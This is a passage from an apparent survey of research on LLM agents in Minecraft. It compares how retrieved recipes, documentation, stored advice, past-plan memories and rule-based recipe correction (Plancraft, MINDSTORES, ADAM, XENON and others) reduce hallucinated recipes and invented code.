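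The next step would be to correct one fault at a time and replay the failed runs from the same saved game. Suppose a researcher does this with 100 failed runs and gets these results.

| Change before the replay | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Correct recipes | 30 |
| A controller that always works | 35 |
| Both | 80 |

Ten runs succeed by luck, so the correct recipes add 20 successes and the better controller adds 25. Making both changes adds 70, which is 25 more than the two separate gains combined. At least 25 of the runs therefore had both faults and would still have failed if only the recipes had been corrected.

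## Retrieving recipes, wiki pages and documentation

The obvious remedy for a false recipe is to let the agent look up the right one. In the full game, agents also fail for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the recipe helped. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) avoids this problem by testing models only on the crafting screen.

### The crafting screen as a test

Plancraft reproduces the screen on which Minecraft players combine items, with 634 of the game's recipes. The agent receives a target item, such as a green bed, and an inventory that contains the necessary materials along with 4, 8 or 16 distractor items. It then has 30 steps to move items between slots or smelt them, and it never walks, mines or writes code.

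The crafting grid has three rows of three squares, labelled A1 to C3. In a "shapeless" recipe the ingredients can go in any squares, while a "shaped" recipe requires a particular arrangement. To make andesite, a kind of stone, an agent can move diorite to B1 and cobblestone to B2. The andesite then appears in an output slot, and the agent moves it to the inventory.

In some versions of the experiment, the agent could also search for an item by name. The search used an oracle retriever, which always returns the correct entry. It looked up the exact name in the game's files and returned every recipe for the item, including which squares to use. If an item had no recipe, the agent received an error message, which could alert it to an invented item. Plancraft also comes with a copy of the wiki, but the experiments did not use it.

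Dagan and colleagues first posted the work in December 2024 and added newer models in 2025. Each model attempted 97 solvable and 20 impossible tasks, five times each. The table shows each model's success on the solvable tasks, first when it could only write down its thoughts between moves and then when it could also search.

| Model | Thinking only (%) | With search (%) | Searches per run | Hard tasks, thinking only (%) | Hard tasks, with search (%) |
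|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 22 | 3.73 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 29 | 1.85 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 52 | 2.75 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 | 30 | 0.79 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 67 | 2.51 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 23 | 1.93 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 39 | 41 | 0.08 | 10 | 10 |

Search more than doubled the success rate of five of the six models that had no extra training. Llama 70B gained the most, 41 percentage points, and was the only model to make real progress on the hard tasks. With search, it also used about 38,000 tokens per run instead of 59,000, because its runs ended sooner.

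Qwen3 30B gained the least from search. It already reasons before each answer, and it succeeded in 27% of tasks with neither search nor the separate thinking action. Adding the thinking action lowered this to 20%. With search it reached 30%, a gain of ten points over the version with only the thinking action, but of three points over the simplest version. It also averaged less than one search per run and looked nothing up in at least a fifth of its runs. An agent that searched more often might therefore have done better, even though the oracle retriever sets an upper limit on the quality of the retrieved text.

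Llama 8B had the opposite problem. It searched more than any other model and still failed 78% of the tasks.

The models' prompts also contained two worked examples, both of which began with a search. In a version where the agent could also give up, removing the examples cut Llama 70B's searches from 2.42 to 1.63 per run and its success rate from 65% to 53%. Fewer searches may explain only part of the drop in success, because the examples also showed how to place the ingredients.

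### What the correct recipe repaired

One task was to make light grey glazed terracotta, which players get by smelting light grey terracotta. The inventory contained one piece of light grey terracotta. Without search, Llama 8B wrote that it had none and that it needed four pieces and some clay. It then planned to make the terracotta from concrete powder and water, and followed this plan until it ran out of steps. With search, the same model read the one-line recipe and smelted the terracotta on its first move.

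In another run without search, Llama 8B completed this task despite making false claims. It wrote that it would have to colour the terracotta with dye from a black bed and moved an item it didn't need, but then smelted the terracotta. Dagan and colleagues measured success, not hallucinations, so they scored this run the same as one without false claims. Their experiment shows that correct recipes help agents finish tasks, but not how many false claims the recipes prevented.

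The results for different types of recipe give a better idea of which failures the search repaired.

| Type of recipe | Llama 8B, thinking only (%) | Llama 8B, with search (%) | Llama 70B, thinking only (%) | Llama 70B, with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting | 18 | 98 | 69 | 100 |
| Shapeless | 23 | 37 | 57 | 80 |
| Shaped | 2 | 22 | 25 | 80 |
| Mixed | 3 | 10 | 12 | 42 |

A smelting recipe practically gives the agent the correct action, and both models almost always followed it. Mixed tasks combine several types of recipe, so the agent has to look up more than one, put the steps in order and keep track of the items it makes. Llama 8B failed nine out of ten of these tasks even though every recipe was available. With search, it made fewer than one invalid move every two runs, so formatting mistakes can't explain the failures.

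The results for shaped recipes are harder to interpret because a search result lists the squares as well as the ingredients, which helps even a model that already knows the ingredients. Llama 70B's rise from 25% to 80% probably includes some cases in which it knew the ingredients but put them in the wrong squares. A search that returned only the ingredients would separate these cases from invented recipes.

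Smaller differences in the table may not mean much. The fine-tuned Llama 8B improved from 65% to 86% on smelting when search became available, even though it hardly ever searched, so something other than retrieval must have caused most of that change. The untrained Llama 8B's improvement from 18% to 98% is far too large to dismiss this way.

Plancraft isolates the effect of the recipe well because the agent only had to craft. The gains would probably be smaller in the full game, where an agent also has to find its materials. A real retriever would reduce them further by sometimes returning the wrong entry.

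### A model that learned not to search

Dagan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,145 plans from a conventional planning program. This raised its success rate without search from 6% to 39%, compared with 22% for the original model with search. Fine-tuning therefore helped this small model more than perfect recipes did, although it may have taught the model the recipes as well as how to use the screen.

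Adding search to the fine-tuned model raised its success rate only from 39% to 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model searched in fewer than one run in ten. Its training plans contained only moves and smelting, with no searches. Dagan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model less able to use new actions. A fairer test of combining the two methods would include searches in the training plans.

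### Recognising an impossible task

In the 20 impossible tasks, the inventory lacked a necessary material. Dagan and colleagues gave some agents an extra action that declared the task impossible and ended the run. They scored these declarations with the F1 measure, which combines precision *P*, the share of declarations that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of impossible tasks that the agent identified:

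$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that declared every task impossible would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.17 (20/117) and an F1 of 0.29, which is a useful baseline for the results below. Dagan and colleagues did not report F1 without search for three of the models.

| Model | F1 without search | F1 with search | Success with search (%) | Success with search and the option to give up (%) |
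|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.32 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 0.36 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 30 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.39 | 23 | 20 |

Search helped Llama 70B here because an agent can't reliably tell that a material is missing until it knows what the recipe requires. In one task, an agent running Llama 8B searched for the diorite wall recipe, saw that it required six diorite, noted that it had none and correctly stopped.

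Llama 8B rarely used the option to give up so well. Its F1 of 0.32 is barely above the baseline, and having the option nearly halved its success on solvable tasks. When it attempted the glazed terracotta with this option, it found the correct recipe but then declared the task impossible, on the grounds that the inventory contained no light grey terracotta, "only a single light_gray_terracotta". Retrieving the right recipe did not prevent a false claim about the inventory. A developer who adds both search and an option to give up to a small model may lose much of what the search gained.

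### Searching real wiki pages

*From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* tested retrieval without an oracle. Its store came from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The planners were two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and Gemma 3 27B, and the controller STEVE-1 carried out their plans in the game. Each agent attempted 66 tasks, 30 times each, in four versions:

- **No retrieval:** the model wrote a plan from the task and a few examples.
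- **GraphRAG:** this general-purpose method breaks documents into short statements, such as "logs, crafted into, wooden planks", and retrieves those connected to the item in question.
- **Recipe graph:** a program traced the target item through a dependency graph of the recipe files and listed the materials and tools it needs.
- **Goal graph:** in the paper's own method, each entry describes a goal, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, with its tools, materials and result. A program finds the matching goal, follows its requirements back to the beginning, and gives the model both the goals and a list of everything it needs.

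The table shows the success rates with Llama 3.2 Vision 90B.

| Task group | No retrieval (%) | GraphRAG (%) | Recipe graph (%) | Goal graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 83.7 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Stone | 57.4 | 37.8 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| Iron | 19.8 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 74.0 |
| Gold | 7.5 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 72.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| Redstone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 49.4 |
| Armour | 23.9 | 26.7 | 31.8 | 54.4 |

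GraphRAG did not help Llama and made it significantly worse at stone tasks. With Gemma, it cut success at making armour from 23.6% to 6.2%. GPT-4o mini built both GraphRAG's store and the goal graph from the same documents, so the documents do not explain the poor results. GraphRAG had split them into 12,388 entries, compared with 703 in the goal graph. When the task was to make a stone axe, it retrieved statements about many other things connected to stone, and the planner had to pick out the relevant ones.

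The goal graph did much better, but only partly because of the retrieved text. The next table shows the results of a separate test, which measured the share of plans that could have achieved their goal if the agent had carried them out perfectly.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 32 | 26 |
| Goals only | 14 | 37 | 22 |
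| List of materials only | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Both | 100 | 83 | 98 |

The retrieved goals already contained every recipe, but on their own they made little difference to two of the models and seemed to hurt Llama's performance. The list of materials worked because a program had added up the quantities. In one example, the GraphRAG plan for a diamond axe made too few sticks, as did the plan without retrieval. A correct stick recipe doesn't prevent this mistake if the model can't work out how many sticks the whole plan needs. The comparison somewhat favours the list, since the plans were scored against the same graph that produced the list.

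Finding the right entry was comparatively easy. GPT-4o mini reworded the instructions in 660 ways, and the top-ranked goal was correct for 97% of them.

Planners also made false claims about things the store did not cover. The recipe graph's plan for a diamond axe included the step "smelt diamond", even though mining the ore with an iron pickaxe yields diamonds directly. The planner had a list of the right materials but no description of how to obtain them. Wiki pages can supply such details, including which tool each ore requires, but recipe files leave them out. This may explain some of the goal graph's advantage over the recipe graph in the gold and diamond tasks.

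A store can itself contain errors, especially if a language model compiled it. In the paper's test, a model rewrote the recipes as ordinary prose, and the goal graph was rebuilt from that prose. Some of the new entries left out the fuel for smelting, and others overstated how much a player gets from mining. The share of workable plans fell from 100% to 97% for Llama and from 83% to 66% for Gemma.

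### MineLlama, VistaWise and QuestLlama

Developers have also built complete agents around retrieval, though these provide weaker evidence about what retrieval contributes. *MineLlama* (Ding and Ito, 2024) runs on a local Llama model. Its planning module looks up recipes to divide the final goal into interdependent subgoals, and its executing module then looks up general Minecraft knowledge to choose an action for each one. This addresses the gap in the diamond axe example, where the planner knew the materials but not how to get them. Ding and Ito tested the agent on seven tasks, but their abstract gives no success rates and mentions no comparison with the same agent without retrieval.

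*VistaWise* does include such a comparison, although its agent runs on the proprietary GPT-4o. The agent plays from the screen, using a small neural network to locate objects such as tree trunks and ores. Its knowledge graph, drawn from online text, connects item names with links such as "can be used to mine". The agent adds the positions of visible objects to the graph as it plays.

To retrieve information, the agent finds every path in the graph from the player to the target item, then keeps only the items that appear in its instructions or on the screen. This worked better than ranking entries by similarity, partly because the entries are bare names with little text to compare. Following links can also find a requirement that a similarity search would miss, such as the furnace that the earlier search for an iron pickaxe left out.

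The agent obtained a diamond in 5 of 15 attempts (33%), compared with 25% for the best earlier agent that played without special access to the game's state. This shows that an agent with retrieval can do well, but the agents also differed in many other ways. The paper's comparison of its agent with and without the knowledge graph is more relevant, although each version made only three attempts. The agent obtained a diamond once with the graph and never without it. The two versions also differed by at most one attempt at each earlier milestone, so a single unlucky run could have produced this result.

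The graph also did not make up for a weaker model. When the VistaWise agent ran on Qwen-VL-Max, it reached the first milestone in all three attempts but never got further. Adding background information about each item to the graph made no clear difference either. With this information, the agent obtained a diamond in 4 of 15 attempts, almost the same as the standard version. Leaving it out reduced token use by about 31%.

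*QuestLlama*, a software project by atomwalk12, adapts Voyager to run on Llama 3, aiming to replace paid models. It retrieves text and stored programs for the model's prompt, and its project page links to a video of the agent playing. The page reports no success rates, so the project shows that someone can build such an agent from free parts, but not that retrieval improves its play.

### Documentation for invented code

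The equivalent remedy for invented code is to retrieve the library's documentation. Jain and colleagues ran the best controlled test of this in cloud programming, using the same Python tasks on which they had measured invalid function calls. Unlike Plancraft, this test measures the errors directly.

The model first writes a call without help. A keyword search on this call then finds the documentation of similar functions, and the model tries again with that text in its prompt. Jain and colleagues began with an oracle retriever and varied how much of the documentation it returned. These are the results for StarCoder2 3B, a small open-weight model.

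| Text added to the prompt | Average tokens | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.8 |
| Function's name | 36 | 52.7 |
| Description in words | 79 | 53.2 |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8 |
| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.1 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8 |

The list of arguments provided most of the benefit. The full documentation was about thirteen times as long and added only two percentage points. The correct name alone was often not enough, because the model still had to guess the arguments.

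Jain and colleagues then used a retriever whose results included the correct entry only half the time. With this retriever, StarCoder2 3B's valid calls rose from 11.6% to 46.1% for rare functions but fell from 84.4% to 67.3% for common ones. The model already knew the common functions, and the wrong documentation misled it. Retrieval stopped hurting performance on common functions only when the retriever was right more than 80% of the time.

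To avoid this, they tried retrieving documentation only when the model seemed to need it. Their method retrieves if the function in the model's first attempt does not exist, or if the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. The table shows the percentage of valid calls with no retrieval, with retrieval every time, and with this selective method, using the same unreliable retriever.

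| Model | Common: none | Common: always | Common: selective | Rare: none | Rare: always | Rare: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 87.8 | 62.0 | 88.3 | 12.4 | 46.4 | 43.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.8 | 24.7 | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Granite Code 20B | 87.8 | 70.2 | 89.8 | 32.2 | 44.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 90.2 | 69.3 | 86.8 | 34.8 | 51.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 54.6 | 94.2 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 55.4 |

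Retrieving every time hurt all five models on common functions, GPT-4o the most. Its score of 54.6% is close to the share of tasks that had the correct documentation, so it may usually have called whichever function the text described. Selective retrieval removed nearly all of this harm and kept most of the benefit for rare functions. CodeGemma 7B, the smallest model in the table, gained the most on rare functions, where its valid calls more than tripled.

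The advantage of the selective method may be slightly exaggerated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after testing StarCoder2 3B on the same benchmark. Even with selective retrieval, about half of the calls to rare functions were invalid, largely because the retriever often missed the correct entry.

These results suggest that documentation could help with a rarely used library such as Mineflayer, but some invented functions have no real equivalent to look up. In the faulty program for collecting dirt, the model passed `dig` a name and coordinates, and the documentation would have shown that it takes a block. A search could not return a working replacement for `bot.inventory.add('dirt')`, because players in survival mode have to collect their materials and a program cannot create dirt in the inventory. The model would have to infer from the search results that it needed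 a different approach.

No game study appears to have compared the same agent with and without retrieved documentation. The closest is *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024), which used language models for a Minecraft building task. One player gives instructions, and the model predicts the moves of a second player, who places the blocks. Adding worked examples to the prompt significantly improved predictions over earlier methods, but worked examples are different from documentation of the available functions.

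Most Minecraft agents don't need to search for functions because every prompt includes a short list of them. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023), an early agent that ran on GPT-3.5, listed functions such as `explore` and `approach` and told the model to use no others. If the list covers everything the agent needs to do, the right description is always in the prompt, but the model may be unable to use it. Park and colleagues tested an agent with a similar list, and eight open-weight models still failed to make a crafting table.

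## Retrieving what worked before

An agent can use documentation to correct a wrong function call, but manuals don't cover a particular model's tendencies, such as writing long, fragile programs for simple tasks. The agent can learn about these by acting and keeping a record. Voyager's skill library is one such record, but it stores only successes, while other agents also learn from failure.

Colle's agent stores a person's advice, and the agent in *MINDSTORES* (Chari, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) stores past plans with their outcomes. Each agent searches its store for entries relevant to the current task and adds them to the model's prompt, which is retrieval in the strict sense. The model can still fail to use the entries or interpret them incorrectly.

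*ADAM* and XENON, an agent by Lee and colleagues, instead keep a dependency graph and correct it by fixed rules. ADAM's planner receives the graph in its prompt without a search. In XENON, an ordinary program reads the graph and lists the items and quantities, and the model only chooses an action for each item. XENON does use retrieval for smaller jobs, such as showing the model which actions worked for similar items.

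| Agent | Language model | What it stores | What corrects an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Voyager (Colle's agent) | Mixtral, open-weight | Advice, as questions and answers | A person |
| MINDSTORES | GPT-4, proprietary | Situations, tasks, plans and outcomes | The model, after reading similar records |
| ADAM | GPT-4-turbo, proprietary | Which items each action needs | Experiments that leave out one item at a time |
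| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-weight | Recipes, and counts of successes and failures | Fixed rules |

### Advice for collecting dirt

Collaborative Voyager is a version of Voyager that reads the game's chat, where a person watching the agent sends it short messages. A language model rewrites each message as a question and answer, and the agent stores the pair. In later runs, the agent retrieves pairs that seem relevant, and the model selects the most useful ones. The model also compares the background information it has generated with the stored pairs and, if they conflict, writes a new answer based on the stored pairs.

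Colle gives four examples of his messages. In one, he told the agent to mine the block directly without equipping a tool, and in another, that `bot.dig` takes a single argument. A wiki page could have supplied the first fact, and the library's documentation the second. In the other two messages, he told the agent to use only `findBlocks` and `mineBlock`, and to keep its function as simple as possible. No reference work would contain these instructions, because they respond to the model's habits.

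In each run, the agent had five attempts to collect a block of dirt. A ten-minute limit stopped programs stuck in infinite loops. The run ended when the agent marked the task complete, and Colle then checked its inventory for dirt. He ran each version 15 times.

Without help, the original Voyager collected dirt once in 15 runs with Mistral 7B, and Collaborative Voyager never did. Colle therefore used Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, for the experiments with advice. The table shows the results, with counts calculated from his percentages. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

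| Collaborative Voyager with Mixtral | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |
| With live advice from a person | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62–96% |
| With stored advice | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |

Even with so few runs, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Live and stored advice differed by only one run, which is too little to show which is better. So there is no need for the explanation Colle suggests, that stored advice works better because it has already led to a success. Runs with stored advice were also somewhat shorter, averaging 179 seconds compared with 227 for the agent alone.

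The only adviser was Colle, who knew the system better than an ordinary player would and could see the agent's internal beliefs. He also tested the store on the same task his advice came from, so finding a relevant entry was easy, and pasting the same advice into every prompt might have worked just as well.

The thesis abstract presents collaboration as a way to address hallucinations, but Colle measured success at collecting blocks, not the number of false claims. An instruction to write simpler programs could raise success without correcting any false belief.

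To test whether the advice would transfer, Colle gave the agent its stored advice about dirt and asked it to collect wood. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The 20% could be 3 of 15 runs, but 15 runs can't give a rate of 50%, so the second figure must come from a different number of runs. If it was 7 of 14, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The experiment is weak evidence that advice transfers even to a very similar task.

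Advice can also conflict. Colle gives the example of an agent that stores both "try to make your code as simple as possible" and an instruction to cover as many edge cases as it can. His agent passes all the relevant advice to the model and lets the model choose. He did not test how often such conflicts cause failure.

### Fine-tuning the same agent

Colle first tried to improve Mistral by fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. In the first round, he trained it on logs of Voyager running on GPT-4, which contained the prompts and GPT-4's answers. In the second, he added the Minecraft wiki and Mineflayer's documentation.

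Neither fine-tuned model collected dirt, so fine-tuning did not help. The original Mistral had collected it only once in 15 runs, so these results aren't evidence that fine-tuning made the agent worse at the task. Runs with the second model averaged 600 seconds, so they all reached the time limit.

Colle had the impression that the second model gave fewer false answers about the game. It still invented a lot of Mineflayer code, which he attributes to a shortage of complex programs to learn from. He did not count either kind of error, and his thesis is inconsistent about whether the false answers decreased, since he writes in an appendix that fine-tuning on the wiki "did not help qualitatively".

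He offers two explanations for the failure. The long wiki pages and code may have made the model's answers less concise. Training on plain documents may also have erased some of its earlier training in following instructions. Either problem could stop an agent from acting on facts it had learned.

The thesis does not show that stored advice is better than fine-tuning in general. Colle fine-tuned Mistral but tested the advice with Mixtral, and the two methods supplied different information. The advice dealt with the mistakes he had seen the agent make on this task, whereas the training data covered the whole game.

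### Plans with their outcomes

MINDSTORES works without a human adviser. After acting, it stores a record in ordinary language of the state *s*, the task *t*, the plan *p* and the outcome *o*. When it has a new task *t*′ in state *s*′, it compares them with each record:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,\text{sim}(s, s') + 0.4\,\text{sim}(t, t')$$

Here sim is cosine similarity. GPT-4 reads the five highest-scoring records, identifies mistakes to avoid and strategies to copy, and writes a plan. The agent then searches again, also comparing plans and giving their similarity a weight of 0.2. GPT-4 uses the outcomes of similar plans to predict whether the new one will succeed. If it predicts failure, it revises the plan and checks again before the agent acts.

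In one example, GPT-4 is asked to craft iron boots and first plans to mine iron with a wooden pickaxe. The records show that this has failed before, so it adds a stone pickaxe to the plan. The agent learned this without a wiki, though a wiki could have supplied the same fact.

The search gives equal weight to the state and the task. A record of the same task (similarity 1) in a rather different state (similarity 0.5) scores 0.6. A record of a loosely related task in an identical state gets the same score, though it may be much less useful.

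Like Voyager's skill library, the store can preserve errors, because it relies on GPT-4 to judge and explain each outcome. A correct plan that failed because the controller got stuck may also later look like a bad plan.

Chari and colleagues tested the agent on 53 Minecraft tasks, with 30 trials each. They compared it with DEPS, an earlier planner that revises its plan after a failure but keeps no memory between episodes. Both agents used the same controller, which performed worse than the one in the original DEPS because of software constraints. The table shows some of the results.

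| Task | DEPS (%) | MINDSTORES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden axe | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Painting | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Stone pickaxe | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Tripwire hook | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| Iron axe | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MINDSTORES did better on 49 tasks, equally well on four and worse on none. The average gain over the eight levels of difficulty was 9.4 percentage points. On a single task, a gain of ten points is only three extra successes and could be chance, but the consistency across tasks is good evidence of a real improvement. (A few of the figures can't come from 30 trials, such as 83.7% for DEPS at making sticks, but the discrepancies are too small to matter.)

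In a separate test, Chari and colleagues kept the agent's stored records across a series of ten tasks. The store grew from 26 records after the agent made a wooden door to 355 after it made a minecart. They report that the agent succeeded at every task and needed only about 200 additional steps to make the minecart. In the main experiment, it had made a minecart in 13.3% of trials. If the character also kept its tools and materials between tasks, the stored records would explain only part of this improvement.

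These results all come from GPT-4. They don't show whether a small open-weight model could learn the right lesson from five past plans, or whether it would copy a plan that suited a different situation.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

ADAM learns recipes by experiment instead of relying on the model's memory. It replaces action names with letters so the model can't infer from a name what an action does. To test an action, the agent starts a new game with every kind of item it has seen so far, performs the action several times, and records which items it used up and gained. GPT-4-turbo reads these records and proposes which items the action needs.

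The agent then tests the proposal by leaving out one item at a time. Suppose the model proposes that making planks takes a log and a crafting table. The agent never gets planks without a log, so it keeps the log in the graph, but it still gets planks without a crafting table, so it removes the table. ADAM can repeat a test several times because actions such as collecting an item sometimes fail by chance.

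This procedure can remove an unnecessary item but cannot add one the model left out, so the agent first checks that the proposed items are enough to produce the result. If they are not, the model must propose a new set. If its proposals keep failing, the agent collects new records.

In the standard game, the learned graph differed from the correct one by about two edges on average, compared with 32 for an empty graph. ADAM obtained a diamond in all three trials, taking 68 steps on average, where a step is one complete action such as crafting planks. Voyager succeeded in two of three trials, with an average of 113 steps, or 75 when it received the diamond and other test tasks as goals.

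*ADAM* reports that its agent was 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier method. This figure compares the earlier method's 75 steps with the 34 needed by a version of ADAM that collects data in several games at once. The ordinary version was only slightly faster than Voyager with its goals set.

ADAM's advantage over Voyager was much larger in a game with altered recipes. ADAM obtained a diamond in two of three trials, while Voyager never made an iron tool within the 200-step limit. Both agents used GPT-4-turbo, which had learned the standard recipes but not the new ones.

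Part of this difference may come from the test. Yu and Lu, who built ADAM, did not update Voyager's messages about missing materials to match the altered game, so Voyager may have received false information about the recipes. ADAM did not depend on these messages.

The method also needs a model that can draw correct conclusions from the records. In another experiment, Yu and Lu counted how often different models reached a correct result after the item-by-item tests.

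| Model | Standard game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 of 35 | 16 of 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on recipes | 27 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on recipes | 5 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

Fine-tuning on the standard recipes did not help Llama 2 70B in the altered game. The smallest model almost always failed, even after training on the recipes. These open-weight models date from 2023, and current models of the same size may do better.

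ADAM also has an advantage over a normal player because it can restart the game with any items it needs to test. Lee and colleagues criticise this as an artificial simplification. XENON starts with an empty inventory and has to collect the ingredients for every test.

### How XENON corrects a recipe

XENON has to work out from a bare "success" or "failure" whether it used the wrong action or the wrong recipe. It does so in six stages:

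1. **Guess the recipes.** The agent first carries out three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond, and records the recipes it observes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then guesses the rest of the graph.
2. **Choose a goal.** The agent looks for items that it has never obtained but whose supposed ingredients it has obtained before. It prefers those whose recipes it has revised least often, and then those that need the fewest different items.
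3. **Try the actions.** For each item, the model chooses between mining, crafting and smelting. The agent counts the successes and failures of each action, stops offering actions that keep failing, and reuses any that work.
4. **Blame the recipe.** Once all three actions have failed too often, the agent concludes that the recipe is wrong. It resets the counts and revises the recipe.
5. **Revise by analogy.** The agent finds the three items with the most similar names among those it has obtained. It combines their ingredients into a new recipe, and increases the quantities with each revision.
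6. **Mark the item as doubtful.** After too many revisions, the agent treats the item as one that may not exist. It also revises the recipes of all items that depend on it.

The test in the third stage uses the number of successes *S* and failures *F* of action *a* for item *v*. The agent rules out the action when

$$F(a, v) \geq S(a, v) + 2$$

An action that has never worked is therefore ruled out after two failures. One that has worked three times is ruled out only after five, so a single accident, such as a controller stuck in water, is not enough to exclude it.

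Each item has a revision count *C*, which starts at 1 and rises by one with each revision. While *C* is 3 or lower, the new recipe calls for 2*C* units of each material and one of each tool or crafting station. When *C* exceeds 3, the agent marks the item as doubtful. The recipe then becomes eight units of every material the agent has used for crafting so far, in case the item is real but hard to make.

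### An invented rivet

Suppose the model guesses that shears take two iron ingots and an "iron rivet", and that a rivet takes one ingot and a crafting table. The game has no iron rivets, and shears take only the two ingots. Suppose also that the agent has already made an iron sword, an iron pickaxe and an iron axe, and that their names are the most similar to both "iron rivet" and "shears". All three take iron ingots, sticks and a crafting table.

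| Revision count | Recipe for the rivet | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 iron ingot, 1 crafting table | Mining, crafting and smelting each fail twice |
| 2 | 4 iron ingots, 4 sticks, 1 crafting table | All three actions fail twice again |
| 3 | 6 iron ingots, 6 sticks, 1 crafting table | All three actions fail twice again |
| 4 | 8 of every material used so far | The agent marks the rivet as doubtful |

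After 18 failed attempts, the agent revises the recipe for shears, whose count rises from 1 to 2. The agent bases the new recipe of four ingots, four sticks and a crafting table on an analogy with the three iron tools.

This recipe is still wrong, but it includes enough iron. The agent crafts the shears, sees that only two ingots have disappeared from its inventory, and records the correct recipe. The model only chose between actions and did not help correct the recipe. If the agent had asked the model for a new recipe, the model might have included the rivet again, as it repeated its false recipe for iron nuggets.

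### What XENON learned

Lee and colleagues let each agent learn for 400 episodes, then measured how accurate its recipes were for the 67 goal items. XENON reached about 0.6 with the STEVE-1 controller and 0.9 with Mineflayer programs, compared with 0.4 for the agents that relied on self-correction or never revised their recipes.

An adapted version of ADAM that started with an empty inventory reached 0.6 with Mineflayer but only 0.1 with STEVE-1. This version had to collect eight units of every known material before it tried anything new, and STEVE-1 never collected more than seven units of gold in an episode.

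In the model's original graph, 12 items depended on an invented item. XENON scored 0.33 for learning their correct recipes, and every other agent scored zero. If 0.33 is a share, as in a similar table in the paper, XENON learned four of the 12 recipes. But the caption calls it a number of recipes, which would make the result much weaker.

XENON can propose an ingredient by analogy only if the agent has already seen it in another recipe. With STEVE-1, the agent learned none of the six redstone recipes, all of which the model had guessed wrong. The agent had never used redstone to make anything, so XENON could not propose it by analogy. With Mineflayer, the agent could gather large quantities of every material and learned five of the six.

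A single missing recipe can also make an agent fail an easy task. After learning with STEVE-1, XENON succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every other wooden item but failed all 31 attempts to make a ladder, probably because it had not learned the recipe.

### Games with altered rules

To test learning without controller failures, Lee and colleagues used MC-TextWorld, a text-only simulation of Minecraft in which every correct action succeeds. They replaced an ingredient in some recipes and changed the required action in others, so that the agent had to, for example, smelt an item that players normally craft. The table shows the share of correct recipes after 3,000 steps at the strongest level of alteration, averaged over 15 runs. "Rules" means XENON's own method.

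| Recipes corrected by | Actions corrected by | Standard game | Altered recipes | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rules | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rules | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | Rules | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | Rules | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

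XENON did equally well in all four games. The model was good at correcting its actions in the standard game but not when the correct action contradicted what it had learned in training. Its corrections to recipes made little difference in the standard game. They helped more when the recipes had changed, but the agent still got most of those recipes wrong.

In another test, the rules changed halfway through, and the agents knew which items had changed but not how. XENON relearned all seven altered items. The agent that relied on self-correction relearned 80% of them when only the recipes had changed, and none when the actions had changed.

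Lee and colleagues also gave every agent the correct recipes for the standard game and then placed the agents in an altered version. Their situation resembled that of an agent retrieving from a wiki for the wrong version of Minecraft. XENON obtained far more of the goal items than the other agents because it could revise the recipes that no longer worked. Reference material is therefore more useful to an agent that can also correct it.

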